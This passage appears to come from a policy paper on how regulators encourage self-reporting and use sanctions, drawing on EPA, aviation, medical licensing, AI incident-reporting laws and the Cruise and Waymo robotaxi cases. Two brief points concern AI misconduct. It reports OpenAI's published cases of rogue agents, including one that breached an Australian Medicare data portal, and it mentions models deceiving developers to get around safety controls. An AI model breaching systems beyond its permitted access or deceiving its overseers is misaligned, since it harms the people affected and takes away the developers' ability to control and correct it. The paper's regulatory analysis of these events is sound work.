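A change in EPA policy may provide a further test. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *EPA Memorandum*, describe a December 2025 memo that tells enforcement staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement. If companies disclose violations because they fear getting caught, disclosures should become less common. But Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* advises companies in Tennessee to disclose while the approach lasts. Companies that expect a stricter EPA later may want to settle old violations now, so disclosures could rise for a while even if the threat of inspection is weaker.

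### How aviation protects people who report

American aviation keeps the agency that collects safety reports separate from the one that punishes people. Under a 1976 agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone can use it to report hazards and mistakes, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). The FAA does not use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident (FAA, 2021). The FAA (2021) also states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

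The FAA may still learn of a violation another way, such as from an air traffic controller. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the FAA can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but waives the sanction if the pilot filed a report in time. According to NASA, the pilot must have filed within 10 days of the event, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have been found guilty of another in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show a pilot to be unqualified. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the sender's name on them.

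The FAA has a separate program for airlines, which are closer to AI deployers because they hold operating certificates as companies. Under this program, the agency generally closes a case without a fine if the airline discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it and then fixes the cause.

It is hard to say how much of the reporting depends on these protections. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity was the system's vital provision. Toffel and Short cite government auditors who found, decades after the system began, that the FAA and NASA still had no formal national program for evaluating its effectiveness. Pilots might file reports to protect themselves, to warn others, or both, and the number of reports alone doesn't show which.

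Denmark's experience is more informative because the rules changed suddenly. In 2001, a new law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for mistakes they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network, records 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after. Protection was not the only change, because the law also made it an offense not to report. This combined leniency for reporting with a penalty for concealment, much as the formal models recommend. The increase is far too large to be explained by controllers making more mistakes, though it doesn't show that flying became safer.

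An AI regulator could copy the separation fairly easily by having a research body collect reports from hospital staff and engineers. Anonymity would be harder to provide, because a report about a robotaxi's braking software might immediately identify the company and perhaps the engineer, whereas thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake.

### Licensing questions that keep doctors from treatment

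Medical licensing shows how a demand for disclosure can backfire. Many state boards have asked applicants about their mental health, and some have asked about any diagnosis or treatment, however long ago. The boards want to find doctors who might endanger patients, but a doctor can avoid having anything to disclose by not seeking treatment.

*Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions* (Dyrbye, West and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 5,829 American doctors. About 40 percent said they would be reluctant to seek formal treatment because it might affect their license. The odds of reluctance were 21 percent higher in states whose forms asked broad questions than in states that asked only about current impairment or did not ask at all. If 37 percent of doctors were reluctant in the states with narrow questions or none, about 42 percent would be reluctant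 in the states with broad questions.

This difference is small compared with overall reluctance, so rewriting the form would probably not remove most of the fear. Doctors may not know what their state asks, or may worry about hospitals and insurers that ask their own questions. States with narrower questions may also differ in other ways, so tracking treatment before and after a state changed its form would be a better test than comparing states at one time.

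Broad questions may not produce much information either. Gold, Andrew and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,106 female doctors in an online group for doctors who are mothers. Almost half believed they had met the criteria for a mental illness at some point but had not sought treatment. Of those with a formal diagnosis or treatment, only 6 percent had disclosed it to their state. Participants volunteered, so the percentages may not apply to all doctors, and some states may not have asked about mental illness.

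In 2018, the Federation of State Medical Boards recommended that boards limit any questions about applicants' mental health to current impairment. An AI regulator could make a similar distinction. If a license application requires a hospital to list every fault it has ever found in its models, the hospital that tests most carefully will have the longest list. Asking which known faults remain unrepaired, and how the hospital looks for new ones, would penalize careful testing less.

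### What AI companies have to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Article 73 of the EU AI Act all require some AI companies to report serious incidents. Because reporting is compulsory, the laws rely mainly on penalties for failing to report rather than on reducing penalties for companies that report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
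| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 15 days after becoming aware |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
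| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them, in some cases until August 2028. Until these rules apply to a system, its provider has little to report under Article 73.

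California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries that result from a stolen model or from loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this substantially raises catastrophic risk. A diagnostic model that missed cancers would not normally qualify. Neither state requires a hospital to report anything as a deployer. In the EU, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and then the authorities.

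The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. If California had a 10 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident, a $1 million fine would add at most $100,000 to the expected cost of not reporting it. A company could easily lose more if a customer canceled a contract over the news. SB 53 also protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, which may encourage reporting more than the fine does by making discovery more likely. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so reporting is less likely to lose a company business.

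### OpenAI's published incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as *Fortune* reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The cases show that a leading developer will publicize some embarrassing failures, but nobody outside the company has a full count, so outsiders can't tell what share it publicized. A competitor that had published none might have safer agents, weaker monitoring or a stricter policy of silence. A regulator that treated the 19 cases as a bad record would give the next company a reason to publish fewer.

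In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". If the effects were minor, California's definition probably did not cover the breach. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to California, not Australia.

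The delay alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was avoiding a sanction. A company might take months to notice what one of its agents did, or it might notice quickly and spend the time investigating, consulting lawyers or hoping that nobody would find out. Only the last is clearly a response to the threat of punishment.

To tell these explanations apart, a regulator would need to know when the incident happened, when someone at the company first had reason to suspect it, and when the company told the authorities. A long gap before anyone suspected it would call for better monitoring, while a long gap afterward would call for a penalty. The EPA's definition of discovery would help, because under it a company gains no time by keeping the news from senior managers.

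## Suspending a whole self-driving fleet: Uber, Pony.ai and Cruise

On October 24, 2023, California suspended the permits that let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), operate driverless cars. Three weeks earlier, one of Cruise's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and state officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. A law firm later worked out, often to the minute, when Cruise's staff learned of it and when they briefed each agency.

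Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so if a fault in one car injures someone, the other cars probably have the same fault. A regulator may therefore have good reason to suspend a whole fleet after a single crash, whereas it can suspend one bad taxi driver and let the company's other drivers keep working.

### Uber in Arizona and Pony.ai in California

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking away from the road. Eight days later, Governor Doug Ducey directed the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's self-driving tests. Arizona didn't require a special permit for tests with a person at the wheel, so the state had no license to suspend and no listed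 grounds for suspension. Ducey instead relied on his executive authority, writing that Uber had failed to meet his expectation that public safety would come first.

Uber had already stopped its tests in every city, so the suspension added little immediate protection. The company closed its Arizona operation two months later and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December. In 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

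California used its testing regulations to act against Pony.ai. In October 2021, one of the company's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, injuring nobody. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless testing permit the next month, and Pony.ai recalled three cars to correct their software. In May 2022, the DMV revoked the company's other permit, for tests with a safety driver, because Pony.ai had failed to monitor its safety drivers' driving records.

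The DMV thus used its heavier sanction for poor supervision of safety drivers, which makes some sense because they are the last protection against faulty software. Pony.ai kept running robotaxis in China, so losing California probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with no other market.

### Halving Cruise's fleet by agreement

After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and the car's passenger was hurt (Hull, 2023), the California DMV asked the company in August 2023 to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed, according to Mission Local (2023) and KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. Cruise would run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night while the DMV investigated. Hull reported for Bloomberg that officials had ordered the cut, but "ordered" seems too strong.

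The DMV also warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, so the company had a strong reason to accept. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's recommendation to use persuasion while keeping a severe sanction in reserve. An agreement is quicker than a formal order, but it leaves no finding about what was wrong. The 2026 rules, covered in the next section, allow the DMV to impose such a restriction without the company's agreement.

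Halving a fleet roughly halves the risk that a fault will hurt someone, but every remaining car still has the fault. Less than seven weeks after Cruise halved its fleet, one of the remaining cars was in the worst crash in the company's history.

### The crash on October 2

The fullest account of the crash and its aftermath is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the regulator of paid rides. At 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing a downtown San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked too late to slow much and hit her at about 19 miles per hour. It stopped for a moment, then tried to pull over with her underneath, reaching about 7 miles per hour. Police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

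Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the dragging to the software's mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to track objects had only her raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the crash as a side impact, and started a maneuver to move the car out of traffic. Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet in this maneuver, but this one stopped after about 20 because it detected interference with a wheel.

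By Cruise's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. The next day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". But one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000, so Cruise's record was too short to show that it was safe to keep driving before the fault was fixed.

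### Two orders and four grounds

The California DMV issued two orders to Cruise on October 24. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended the deployment permit, which Cruise needed for its commercial service. A separate order (California DMV, 2023) suspended the permit for testing without a driver. Each order gives one ground about the car and one about disclosure.

| Permit | Legal ground | The DMV's reason |
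|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles are not safe for the public's operation | The car moved with a pedestrian underneath it |
| Deployment | The company misrepresented safety information | Cruise did not disclose that movement on October 3 |
| Driverless testing | People's safety requires immediate suspension | Test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same way |
| Driverless testing | An act or omission makes the testing an unreasonable risk | The omission kept the DMV from evaluating the cars promptly |

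Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). This exception was appropriate to the fault because a person at the wheel could have kept the car from moving again. It also let Cruise test repairs on real streets.

The suspension had no fixed length. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not at first given the DMV the complete video.

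Cruise had 5 days to request a hearing on the deployment permit, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on the testing permit. Neither request would have paused the suspension. The 21-day limit is the kind of safeguard that the New York racing law in *Barry v. Barchi* lacked. Justice Brennan's doubt about urgency in that case applies here too, because the DMV had the full video on October 13 but did not suspend the permits until 11 days later, after questioning Cruise about why the car had moved.

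The suspension seems to have sped up the repair. Cruise ran its cars for three weeks with a fault that its engineers had identified on the first day. Within three days of the suspension, it decided to pause driverless service in every city. On November 2 it filed a recall of 950 vehicles to install new software that it said would have kept the car still on October 2. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation on October 16, so Cruise was also under federal pressure.

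### What Cruise's staff knew and what they told officials

Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Its findings about internal messages are therefore more reliable than its findings about meetings, for which it had only one side's memories and notes.

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity wrote in an internal channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on after stopping. Managers discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed any officials on October 3. Under the EPA's definition, a company discovers a violation when any employee or agent has reason to believe it occurred, so the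 reporting period would have started by 3:45 a.m. and perhaps the night before.

Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Officials | Briefing on October 3 | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | The full video, with connection problems |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | A video that froze or stopped; Cruise sent a copy at 1:40 p.m. |
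| DMV and highway patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; Cruise sent the full video on October 13 |
| Utilities commission | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | No video; Cruise sent it on October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire departments | 3:30 p.m. | The full video several times, with no problems |

Cruise's staff did not raise the dragging themselves in any of these briefings. In the last one, the officials noticed the car moving, asked about it and got a truthful answer. So the plan could work, but only if the connection held and somebody asked the right question. Cruise's contact for the utilities commission said he had offered to show the video by phone, but the commission's analyst swore that he had not.

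Cruise's own notes show that staff knew its account was missing the car's second movement. Before the NHTSA briefing, a deputy general counsel called this movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case someone asked about it. Nobody did, and the team marked the question as not discussed. Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Senior staff put most of their effort into correcting early news stories that had blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and they kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after they knew it had moved again.

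Cruise also had something to gain from a calm meeting with the DMV, whose director was at Cruise's offices that morning to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. The meeting had been arranged before the crash. Cruise's chief legal officer attended and later said he hadn't known then about the dragging. If so, he met the regulator without knowing the most important fact about the crash, which more than 100 people at Cruise knew.

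Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the woman forward, although the agency requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise gave the job to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first report. In the update due ten days after the crash, he reported nothing new. Cruise included the dragging in the 30-day report after GM pressed for it.

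### Carelessness or concealment

In both orders, the DMV wrote that the footage it saw at the October 3 meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. One Cruise employee at the meeting remembered the footage the same way, but several others said the DMV had seen the whole video at least once. A search of the presenter's computer could not determine which account was correct.

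The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The 12-second clip linked in the meeting's agenda ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, so it doesn't match the DMV's description, but a full video that froze or paused after the first stop would. At least two people told Quinn Emanuel that in the NHTSA meeting an hour earlier, the same presenter had paused the video after the impact, started taking questions and never resumed it.

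Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise would probably not have sent the video to NHTSA the same day if it had wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV. This is a good argument against an organized plan, but it is weaker against the possibility that individual employees kept quiet once they saw that nobody had noticed. Some employees recalled hearing that colleagues felt lucky the DMV had missed the dragging. When the DMV asked for footage on October 10, Cruise waited until October 13 and then showed a version without the camera angles that best captured the movement. It uploaded the full video later that day, after the DMV objected.

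Cruise later admitted more than its lawyers had found. In November 2024, it accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission doesn't prove what any one employee was thinking, because a company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, but it makes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent harder to rely on.

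The DMV did not need to determine Cruise's motive, because its misrepresentation ground for suspension does not mention intent. The case also suggests that regulators should prefer written reports to briefings. Cruise's first report to NHTSA can still be compared with the instruction to describe events after the crash, but there is now no way to establish what the DMV saw at the October 3 briefing. An AI regulator could ask deployers to answer a fixed list of questions in writing, including what the system did after the first failure, and to name a person responsible for the answers.

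### Fines and the cost of losing a permit

The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a commission judge asked why it shouldn't pay the larger sum. A daily fine gives a company a reason to correct an omission sooner, but at this rate withholding information for a full year would cost only about $2.7 million. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024).

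NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*, Associated Press). Cruise also had to report regularly on its operations and meet the agency every quarter (*Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*, Transport Topics). The criminal case added a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms.

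The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. GM (2024) later expected to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year, or at least $2.7 million a day, by ending the robotaxi work and restructuring Cruise. The penalties were therefore less than one day of the planned savings. Cruise's reported $8 million settlement with the injured woman was almost four times as large as the penalties.

Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than the three penalties, although little of the loss was in fares. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. A company in that position gives up no profit when it stops carrying passengers, but it still has to pay for engineers and offices during the delay. If it spends $1 billion a year, a month's delay costs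 about $83 million, roughly 40 times the three penalties combined, though some of that spending still buys useful engineering.

Investors' expectations fell too. Bensinger (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes* that an outside firm's estimate of Cruise's internal share price dropped from $24.27 to $11.80 in one quarter. The crash, the recall and the nationwide pause also contributed to the drop, so it can't be attributed to the suspension alone.

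This changes the earlier argument that suspension automatically scales with what an activity earns. For an AI company that is still losing money, the severity of the sanction depends on what its owners hope to earn later. A suspension could ruin a start-up with nervous investors, while a patient parent company might accept the same suspension as an expensive delay.

The suspension also came faster than the fines. The DMV stopped the cars 22 days after the crash, while the first of the three fines took more than eight months. If regulators could only have fined Cruise, the cars would have stayed on the road until the company grounded them itself, which its leaders had already declined to do.

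### Why GM gave up on robotaxis

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, more than 13 months after the suspension. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the suspension. That omission is weak evidence that the suspension did not contribute to the decision, because a company has little reason to blame its own misconduct in a press release.

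The suspension clearly damaged Cruise. Vogt resigned soon after the crash, and the company later fired nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Cruise had not regained its California driverless permits when GM withdrew. Meanwhile, its rival Waymo was expanding into more cities. Cruise's absence therefore contributed to the competition that GM gave as a reason for leaving.

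But GM did not abandon Cruise when California suspended its permits. In June 2024, GM said it would give Cruise another $850 million. By the end of that year, Cruise was running cars with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston and planned to start charging for driverless rides in Texas early in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters*. California had no power to stop Cruise from operating in Texas. Cruise had itself decided to pause nationwide, though the crash and the suspension had made that hard to avoid.

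Other carmakers left the business without losing a permit. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. By the time GM withdrew, Tesla was the only American automaker still pursuing robotaxis (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). GM had hoped Cruise would bring in $50 billion by 2030 and help double GM's revenue, but the business was very far from that even before the crash.

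The suspension probably brought GM's exit forward and may have tipped a close decision, but it is unlikely to have ended a business that was close to making money. Uber's case is similar, since it sold its self-driving division more than two years after Arizona's suspension and after resuming testing. In both cases, the sanction fell on an expensive project that the parent company could abandon. A regulator deciding whether to suspend such a company has to consider that the company may never return, even if the order is temporary.

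### Candor or caution

A rival could conclude from Cruise's experience that it should tell every regulator everything on the first day. Disclosing the dragging would have taken one more sentence in each meeting on October 3 and done Cruise little harm compared with what followed. The dragging was also almost certain to be discovered, because the police, the fire department and the city's transport agency all saw the video that afternoon.

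A rival's lawyer might doubt that candor would have prevented the suspension, because half of the DMV's grounds concerned the car's behavior and would have applied even to a company that disclosed everything. The DMV has not said whether it would have suspended Cruise if the company had been candid. If it would have, candor would only have brought the suspension forward by three weeks. That would have been better for pedestrians, but it would not meet the self-reporting model's condition that reporting must leave the company better off than silence. The DMV could have been clearer by stating how much of the suspension was for the car's behavior and how much for the failure to disclose.

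The prosecutors listed Cruise's internal investigation, the publication of its findings, and its sharing of documents and witnesses among their reasons for the agreement. Rewarding these steps encourages companies to cooperate once the government has opened a case, as it had with Cruise. It gives them less encouragement to disclose a failure that nobody else has noticed.

Eleven people involved in the briefings had left Cruise by January 2024, and their own chat messages provided the most damaging evidence. Staff at other companies might learn from this to speak up in meetings, or to put less in writing. A license condition that requires deployers to keep incident records would make putting less in writing riskier.

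The habits that got Cruise into trouble may also be common among AI companies. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that the conduct criticized in the report is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology firms would have been. If that is right, many AI deployers would enter a licensing system expecting to answer only the questions a regulator asks. It was GM, with its long experience of car safety rules, that pushed for a complete report.

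To test whether rivals became more open after Cruise's punishment, researchers could measure how long each robotaxi company took to file a complete account of its crashes before and after October 2023. They could also use police records to find crashes or details that the companies left out. Shorter delays would suggest openness, while fewer cars on the road or slower expansion would suggest caution, and a company could show both. With only a handful of companies to compare, researchers would find it hard to separate the effect of Cruise's punishment from the effects of better software and new reporting rules.

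## Restricting part of a service: California's 2026 rules and Waymo

In August 2023, the California DMV had to ask Cruise to put fewer cars on the road, because state rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. New rules that it adopted on April 28, 2026 let it impose restrictions short of suspension. Less than seven months later, it used one to ban Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways, while Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

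### Getting a permit

A company must now get three permits in turn, for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase and heavy ones 500,000. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and that the DMV will judge its substance and may bring in outside experts.

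The mileage requirement is low. A fleet that injured someone every 100,000 miles on average would have about a 37 percent chance of finishing both test phases without injuring anyone. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, so its cars averaged 100,000 miles in less than two days. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the safety case and from what the DMV does after the service starts.

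The DMV has a lot of discretion at both stages. Before it grants a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. A company also needs the DMV's approval for seven kinds of later change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. These can require more test miles and a revised safety case, which gives companies a reason to delay them. The rules may not last, since the California Teamsters have vowed to challenge them in court.

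### From a police notice to revocation

Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as a clear danger to others. The DMV can then ask for video and driving data.

| Step | When the DMV or police can use it | What the company must do |
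|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation | Send the notice to the DMV |
| Preliminary information notice | The DMV has questions about violations or risky driving | Answer them |
| Restriction | Public safety requires it | Stay within the limits and show with data that it has fixed the problem |
| Suspension or revocation | The service poses an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard, among other grounds | Stop operating under the permit |

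A restriction can limit the size of the fleet, where and when it runs, its speed, or the weather it runs in. It can also require the company to put safety drivers back in the cars.

The California State Assembly's paper objects that the notices carry no specified penalty and that nobody knows what the DMV will do with them. A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine, and loses their license after enough violations. The DMV presents the notices mainly as a source of information, crediting them with "enhancing visibility and accountability". It would have to impose any punishment through the permit, since it can restrict a company whose notices reveal a dangerous pattern.

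The DMV's position is reasonable on fines, because a few hundred dollars would mean nothing to Alphabet. But human drivers also lose their licenses after a known number of violations, and California has set no such number for companies. The DMV could publish a threshold in notices per million miles, so that it didn't penalize large fleets for their size. That would make its response more predictable, as the NRC's action matrix does for nuclear reactors.

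The notices have another weakness that would be easy to fix. Officers leave the notice in the car with the registration papers and don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the police have no clear way to check that the company forwarded it. A company that failed to forward an embarrassing notice might face no consequences, and the DMV would be judging the fleet from an incomplete record.

The rules do give the DMV better information in other ways. Companies with commercial permits must now report crashes, miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Previously the DMV learned of immobilizations from social media and the news. During a San Francisco blackout on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get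 cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also order cars to stay out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Ignoring the officials' order can lead to a restriction or a suspension.

### The construction zones of April and May

Waymo's cars were already having trouble with freeway construction when the rules came in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists one incident on April 11 and five on April 19 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

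On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. In a post the next day, reproduced by SFist (2026), a passenger wrote that his car had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". Waymo told reporters that its cars drove safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

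The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. That week Waymo confirmed it had paused freeway rides and said it expected to resume them soon, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. On June 8 its safety board decided on a recall covering all 3,871 cars capable of driving on freeways without a driver. Waymo owned the whole fleet and the repair was new software, so no car had to visit a garage. The update began on June 16, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). On July 29, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides were returning.

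It is unclear how much of this the state required. The DMV has since referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18, without saying who imposed them. According to Waymo's filing, its own committee imposed the freeway restrictions and meant to keep them until it had found and addressed the causes. If the committee acted alone, Waymo also decided when the repair was good enough.

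### The November ban

Closed-lane incidents continued after the repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that new recall documents list eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The last three probably occurred when Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places it in the previous week, which fits November 9 but not November 5.

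According to Rivers, a day after Burlingame a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. It tried to get around them, briefly using the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Another driver's video of the encounter spread widely.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the cars' "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment were an "imminent hazard to public safety". That finding would have supported revoking the permit, so the DMV chose a much milder sanction than the law allowed. If the November 9 date is right, the DMV also acted within two days of the Burlingame incident, much faster than it did against Cruise.

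The ban has no fixed end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the evidence and decide whether to lift the ban. In the meantime, Waymo can test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

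California's order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides there too. Its service on city streets continued, with more than half a million trips a week across the country.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, both covering its fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for the closed freeway lanes. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix as of November 30. The other is for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

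### Why the earlier steps did not prevent a recurrence

Waymo already had strong reasons to fix the fault in May. A crash with a road crew could have led to a suspension like Cruise's, and Waymo gave up freeway rides for about two months, apparently without an order from the state. It still failed to fix the fault permanently. A fine in June would probably have changed little, because Waymo seems to have lacked the ability to fix the fault more than the will.

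Pressure might still have affected the timing. Waymo was expanding and planned to provide a million paid rides a week, and a company in a hurry may accept weaker proof that its repair works. If the DMV had demanded in July the evidence it demanded in November, testing might have exposed the remaining fault, or the cars might have passed the tests and still failed in October.

The incident counts don't show whether the June update helped. Waymo's first recall filing describes 13 incidents over 38 days in April and May, and the November documents describe 11 over 40 days. The rate per freeway mile could have fallen a lot if the cars were driving many more freeway miles by autumn, or hardly at all if they weren't. The later count also starts on October 1, so it excludes August and September.

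Federal investigators are looking into a similar problem with school buses. Late in 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. That count also depends on how many miles the cars drove. Still, a regulator that has seen two faults continue after repairs has good reason to keep a restriction in place until it has evidence that the next repair works.

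Getting that evidence could take a long time. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3.6 days. Test cars with specialists at the wheel might now cover a tenth as many freeway miles per day as the driverless cars did. If nothing had been fixed, they would then have an incident about every 36 days. They would need about 110 days without one before the DMV could be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. The actual wait would be longer because incidents come in clusters, as when three cars entered the same closure.

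Waymo could speed this up by sending test cars toward closures or by staging closures on a track. But staged tests tend to cover situations that engineers have already thought of, and the June repair presumably passed tests of that kind. The new rules let the DMV address the remaining doubt by lifting the ban gradually, for instance by first allowing 20 cars on one freeway.

### What the restriction achieved

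The ban immediately removed the hazard from California's freeways through incapacitation rather than deterrence. Two rounds of voluntary restrictions and a recall had removed it only briefly.

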